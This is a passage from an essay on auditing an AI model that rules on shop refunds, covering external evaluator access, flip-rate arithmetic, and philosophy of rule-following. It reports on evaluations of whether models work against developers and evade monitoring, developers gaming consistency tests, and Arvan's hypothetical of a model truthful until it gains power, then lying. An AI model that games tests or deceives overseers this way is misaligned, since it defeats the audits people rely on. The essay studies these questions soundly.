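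OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, announced in November, are narrower. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive, depending on the evaluation. The list includes source code, training data and model checkpoints (saved copies of a model). Someone who could run their own code on a checkpoint could do every test in the refund audit. But *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce will have six weeks with a handful of models and may use some of its own tools, but it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

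Goodfire's task is the closest in technique to the internal part of the refund audit. According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), its researchers will analyse the inside of OpenAI's models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The four assessments concern matters such as whether a model works against its developer and whether the developer's monitoring would detect this, and none is about whether a model applies a vague rule consistently.

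By December, Apollo and OpenAI were disputing the terms. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the evaluation as covering only one part of one model's training, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). OpenAI's Mark Chen replied that Meinke had misrepresented Apollo's initial access and that Apollo could ask for more.

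A refund audit needs a different kind of access from these safety assessments. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model is not enough, partly because some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally before release. The shop's customers encounter only the finished model, so its auditor has less need to watch training or interview the developer's staff. The auditor mainly needs permission to read and edit the activations of the version the shop uses.

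The developers' commitments are voluntary, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out, and no audit law seems to require tests like these. One of the closest, New York City's Local Law 144, requires an independent bias audit of automated tools that employers use for hiring and promotion, including a comparison of selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. It doesn't cover refunds or require minimal pairs or access to a model's internals. A hiring tool could select men and women at the same rate and still change its decision on many applicants when only the name changed, as long as the changes in each direction balanced.

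## Does consistency show that a model complies with a rule?

This audit mostly tests whether a model is consistent. How well consistency indicates compliance with the shop's refund rule depends on whether the rule requires one particular ruling or permits either.

### What a flip proves

Suppose two versions of a letter differ only in spelling, and the rule requires the same ruling for both. If the model grants one refund and refuses the other, one of the rulings must be wrong, even if nobody can say which. If the rulings differ in 24% of pairs (the flip rate), then 100 pairs contain at least 24 wrong rulings out of 200, so the error rate is at least 12%, or half the flip rate.

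This calculation uses the whole flip rate, not just the excess over the noise floor, because rulings that are wrong by chance also count as errors.

Testing more versions of each letter can raise the minimum error rate an audit can establish. If the model grants seven of ten versions and refuses three, at least three of the ten rulings (30%) are wrong. Comparing the same versions in pairs gives a flip rate of 47% (21 of 45 pairs) and so a minimum error rate of only 23%, half the flip rate.

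Consistency works best as a stand-in for compliance if the model's mistakes are random. If each ruling has an independent chance e of being wrong, the flip rate is 2e(1 − e). A flip rate of 2% then means that the model is wrong either about 1% or about 99% of the time, and testing the model on a few letters with obvious answers would rule out the second. The auditor could then estimate the model's accuracy without knowing the correct ruling on any borderline letter.

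### Wrong every time

But mistakes on two versions of the same letter are rarely independent, because the same model reads both. Suppose a model takes "reasonable excuse" to mean only illness. It will refuse everyone whose house burned down, however they spell, so these mistakes never produce a flip.

If f is the flip rate and w is the share of pairs on which both rulings are wrong, then

error rate = f/2 + w

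Since w can be anything from 0 to 1 − f, the error rate lies between f/2 and 1 − f/2. A flip rate of 24% is compatible with any error rate from 12% to 88%, and a flip rate of zero is compatible with any error rate from 0% to 100%.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that an AI system has a false belief when it consistently gives the same wrong answer. Similarly, a low flip rate may show that the model has settled on a reading of the rule, but that reading could be wrong.

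An auditor can catch some of these models by checking that relevant facts change the ruling. The table shows four invented models. Half of the test letters have a clearly good excuse and half have none. Half of the good excuses are illnesses.

| Model | Rulings changed by spelling | Rulings changed by removing a good excuse | Correct rulings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule | 0% | 100% | 100% |
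| Refuses everyone | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Accepts only illness | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| Reverses the rule | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The last model refuses refunds to customers with good excuses and grants them to customers with none. It passes both consistency tests, so an auditor can detect its errors only by using letters with known answers. The invented audit included 200 clear cases for this purpose.

### When the rule permits either ruling

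The minimum error rate applies only to cases that have a correct ruling. Dworkin and Williamson would apply it to the customer with flu, but if Hart or Shapiro is right, the model may grant or refuse that refund, and a flip proves no error. When a test includes some letters that the rule leaves open, the auditor has to allow for them. If 24% of pairs flip and the rule leaves up to 10% of pairs open, at least 14% of pairs contain a mistake, so at least 7% of rulings are wrong. Every letter in the invented audit's main test was borderline. If the rule left all of them open, the 12% flip rate for spelling would not prove that any customer got the wrong ruling.

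A customer could still complain that the choice was arbitrary. Marmor (2004), in *Should Like Cases Be Treated Alike?*, argues that the principle of treating like cases alike adds a requirement of its own only in cases like these. In other cases, as Westen argues, applying the reasons correctly is enough. In an example much like Greenawalt's twins, an armed robber is sentenced to ten years when anything from eight to twelve would be appropriate. A second robber, whose case is the same in every relevant respect, gets twelve. He can't say that twelve years is too long for the crime, but he might say that it is unfair because the first robber got ten.

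Marmor finds some merit in this complaint, but not enough to require uniform decisions. Uniformity reassures people that nobody is biased against them, but public reasons and appeals may do this better, and a prejudiced judge can usually find some difference between two cases to justify treating them differently. Uniformity also makes decisions predictable, which matters more for taxes than for punishments. But varied decisions can be useful too, since courts may learn from trying different solutions or may want to serve populations with different preferences. Marmor concludes that there is no general answer to whether decisions should be uniform.

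His reasons for tolerating different rulings do little to excuse a spelling penalty. He notes that experiments are pointless unless somebody monitors the results, and a shop that doesn't know about the penalty can't learn from it. The penalty also doesn't serve customers with different preferences. Unlike the second robber, an auditor can change one detail and run the case again to find out whether that detail affected the decision.

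Dworkin valued consistency more highly. In *Law's Empire*, he argued for an ideal he called integrity, which requires a government to act on a single, coherent set of principles towards everyone. He imagined a law that allows abortion only for women born in odd-numbered years. The compromise would give each side of the debate something, but no coherent view of abortion could justify the distinction. Similarly, the shop could defend being generous or strict towards customers with flu, but it would struggle to defend being generous only towards those who spell well. Dworkin meant integrity as an ideal for political communities, so it is less clear that a shop owes it to its customers.

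Marmor and Dworkin would probably disagree about a model that decided open cases at random. For Marmor, different decisions in similar cases are not incoherent if the reasons never determined the result. Dworkin would say that the reasons nearly always do determine it, so the model should have kept looking for the right ruling. A spelling penalty is harder to defend on either view because the shop has rejected spelling as a reason.

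### Consistency with an early mistake

Consistency can also preserve a bad ruling. If the model wrongly refused the first customer with flu, consistency would require it to refuse later customers with flu too. Precedent has this effect in law, where judges must sometimes follow decisions they disagree with, as Caputo explains in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*.

The tests in a refund audit don't require the shop to repeat its past decisions. They compare two versions of a letter read by the same model under the same prompt, so the shop can correct its reading of the rule without failing them, as long as it applies the new reading to everyone who writes afterwards. Dworkin also distinguished integrity from repeating past decisions, and thought that it would sometimes require a court to depart from them.

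A more difficult objection is that a consistent model may settle a question that people should keep discussing. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a term has several legitimate meanings and a model picks one, bypassing the usual ways of debating the choice. People and institutions settle meanings too, but a model does it on a much larger scale, its users are more likely to take its answer as final, and there is often no procedure for challenging it. In 2023, for example, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to look for library books that a new law prohibited because they depicted "sex acts". The paper points out that the Bible is a borderline case, and that a yes-or-no answer hides the ambiguity.

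They criticise the study of 56 constitutional rules by He and colleagues for treating disagreement between models as noise to remove. They argue that this disagreement shows reasonable people can read the rules differently, and that full agreement might be more troubling because it would create the illusion of a single correct reading. Their supporting example is the American judge Kevin Newsom, who asked a language model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping", which would decide an insurance dispute. The model confidently said yes, but said no when prompted differently. A perfectly consistent model would have given the judge less reason to notice that the word could be read both ways.

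Consistency can also harm customers. If ten shops rent the same model, and it applies "reasonable excuse" strictly, all ten will refuse a customer with flu.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to choose a meaning to be useful, and a refund model must eventually grant or refuse each request. They also describe a use for inconsistency. In a system for moderating online content, a model judges each case under several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the system treats the case as borderline and sends it to the people who write the policy.

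This method changes the wording of the rule, while the refund audit changes irrelevant details of the customer's letter. If the ruling changes when "reasonable excuse" becomes "good reason", the shop may learn that its rule is unclear, whereas a change when the customer misspells "hospital" shows only that the model has a fault. The shop can therefore require the same ruling across spellings without requiring it across readings of the rule.

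### Training for the test

A developer who knew that auditors count flips could train a model to produce fewer of them. If the training rewarded nothing else, the model could score perfectly by refusing everyone. The model might instead learn to ignore the kinds of spelling mistake used in training but still penalise missing punctuation or regional dialect.

Evidence from arithmetic makes this a reasonable worry. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) tested models on addition. The models were almost perfect on numbers of the lengths seen in training, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. The rule for addition is the same for long numbers, so Barman and colleagues argue that the accuracy of a model that had learned it should decline gradually at worst. They also looked at six remedies from earlier research. Many helped with longer numbers,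 but none eliminated the collapse. A similar collapse in how a model applies "reasonable excuse" to unfamiliar letters would be much harder to notice than a wrong sum, which anybody can spot.

Auditors can make the test harder to game by keeping some edits secret and replacing them for each audit. They can also include clear cases and changes to relevant facts, so a model that refuses everyone will fail. But each set of letters is finite, and Barman and colleagues doubt that success on any finite set can show that a model has learned a general rule.

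### Plus and quus

Their doubt comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke's 1982 reading of Wittgenstein. Imagine someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 and now answers "68 plus 57" with 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant "quus", which is defined as follows:

- if both numbers are below 57, x quus y = x + y
- otherwise, x quus y = 5

All of the person's earlier answers fit quus as well as they fit addition, so the sceptic asks why the right answer now is 125 and not 5. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) quotes Wittgenstein's remark that "every course of action can be made to accord with the rule".

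The refund model's rulings have the same problem. They might fit both the shop's rule and a rule that agrees with it for the first 10,000 letters and then refuses everyone. Less contrived alternatives matter more in practice. If every successful excuse so far was an illness or a fire, the rulings fit both a rule that excuses any obstacle outside the customer's control and a rule that excuses only illness and fire. The auditor can distinguish these two rules by sending a letter about a burglary. New letters can eliminate any alternative that disagrees with the model's rulings on them, but others will always fit.

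One reply is that a model has a disposition to answer in certain ways, including in new cases. Barman and colleagues object that we would then need to know whether the disposition is for plus or for quus. Kripke's own answer, as *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) describes it, relies on public practice, communal agreement and shared standards of correction. A person counts as following the rule for addition because other people keep checking and correcting their answers. Barman and colleagues point out that a test compares a model's answers only with a fixed record of past judgements. The shop could come closer to such a practice by letting customers appeal and having staff correct the model's rulings. This would supplement the audit but would not make its results conclusive.

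In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article for Scientific American, the philosopher Arvan (2025) draws the much stronger conclusion that safety tests can never reliably establish that a model is aligned with human values. He compares the rule "tell humans the truth" with a rule to tell the truth until the model gains power over humanity at the start of 2026, and then to lie. All the evidence collected before that date fits both rules. The date has passed, but any later one would make the same point. Arvan argues that looking inside the model doesn't help, because researchers can observe its internal workings in only a tiny fraction of possible situations. He concludes that society will have to control AI as it controls people, through policing, military force and social incentives.

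Arvan is right that no audit can guarantee future behaviour, but some alternative rules are still more likely than others. A refund model that changed its policy after 10,000 letters would need some way to count them, and ordinary training on refunds wouldn't reward counting. The concern is more serious for a model that has something to gain by behaving well during tests, as Arvan thinks some models do.

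The argument also weakens a failed audit far less than a passed one. An auditor who relies on a pass has to predict how the model will treat other letters, and the sceptic can always offer a rule under which the prediction fails. If spelling has already changed a ruling, the auditor doesn't need a prediction. The sceptic could still ask why spelling is irrelevant under "reasonable excuse", but the shop's signed relevance list settles that for the audit.

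### What the inside of the model adds

Evidence from inside a model can show which rule it uses when several rules fit its behaviour equally well. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, imagines a network that correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Its answers might fit both a rule about pointed and floppy ears and a rule about slit and round pupils. Budding argues that a network can have *tacit knowledge* of a rule, meaning that it never states the rule but contains an internal structure that corresponds to it and causes its behaviour. An auditor who found and altered that structure could learn whether the network was using ears or pupils.

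Budding concedes that how we describe such a structure depends partly on the observer and the concepts available. Chalmers adds that we can know nearly everything about a model's calculations, unlike those of a human brain. But he notes that theories that derive an internal state's meaning from how the system uses it often allow several meanings. Internal evidence therefore narrows down the rules a model might be following, but not necessarily to one.

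It is most useful for showing that a ruling depends on something the rule excludes. In the invented audit, for example, patching the credibility reading showed that the ruling depended on spelling. Showing this matters most in an open case, where a mistake can't be identified from the ruling alone.

Showing that the model gave a *permitted* consideration the right weight is harder. For example, two models might both ignore spelling and grant the refund if the severity of the obstacle, minus a penalty for each day of delay, is at least 1.

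| Invented letter | Severity | Days late | Penalty of 0.2 per day | Penalty of 0.4 per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 10 | 3 | 9.4 (grant) | 8.8 (grant) |
| Flu | 4 | 9 | 2.2 (grant) | 0.4 (refuse) |
| Did not feel like writing | 0 | 9 | −1.8 (refuse) | −3.6 (refuse) |

Both models are right about the clear cases and perfectly consistent across spellings. An auditor who could read the penalties from the activations still couldn't say which model was correct, because the shop has never said how much a day of delay should count. The auditor could use internal evidence to find that a model gave delay no weight or counted severity against the customer, since either would contradict the relevance list, but the list doesn't set exact weights.

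Better tools would not remove this limit. Chalmers hopes for systems that record an AI's beliefs and goals, along with its reasons for them. A perfect record might show that the model refused the refund because it judged nine days too long, but not whether nine days *is* too long. The auditor also could not train a probe to recognise correct rulings in borderline cases because, as Chalmers points out, training a probe requires examples whose true answers are known. People can label letters by whether the customer was in hospital, but they have no agreed labels for whether a borderline excuse was reasonable.

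### Condition, evidence or separate virtue?

When the rule requires a particular ruling, a model that fully complies must give that ruling regardless of the customer's spelling, so compliance requires consistency. Consistency alone is only weak evidence of compliance, because a model that is always wrong can be just as consistent. The evidence is stronger if the model also responds to relevant facts and gets the clear cases right, since fewer misreadings of the rule would pass all three tests.

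If compliance only means giving a ruling that the rule permits, a model can comply without being consistent in cases where the rule permits either ruling. Avoiding arbitrariness is then a separate virtue. A shop that decided open cases by drawing lots would be somewhat arbitrary, and one that penalised spelling mistakes would be more so, because its own rule excludes spelling as a consideration.

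But a rule can also restrict the reasons for a decision, as Title VII does for race and sex in employment. Penalizing spelling would breach such a rule in open cases too. Whether the refund rule works this way is unclear from the words "reasonable excuse", but the shop agreed to disregard spelling when it signed the relevance list.
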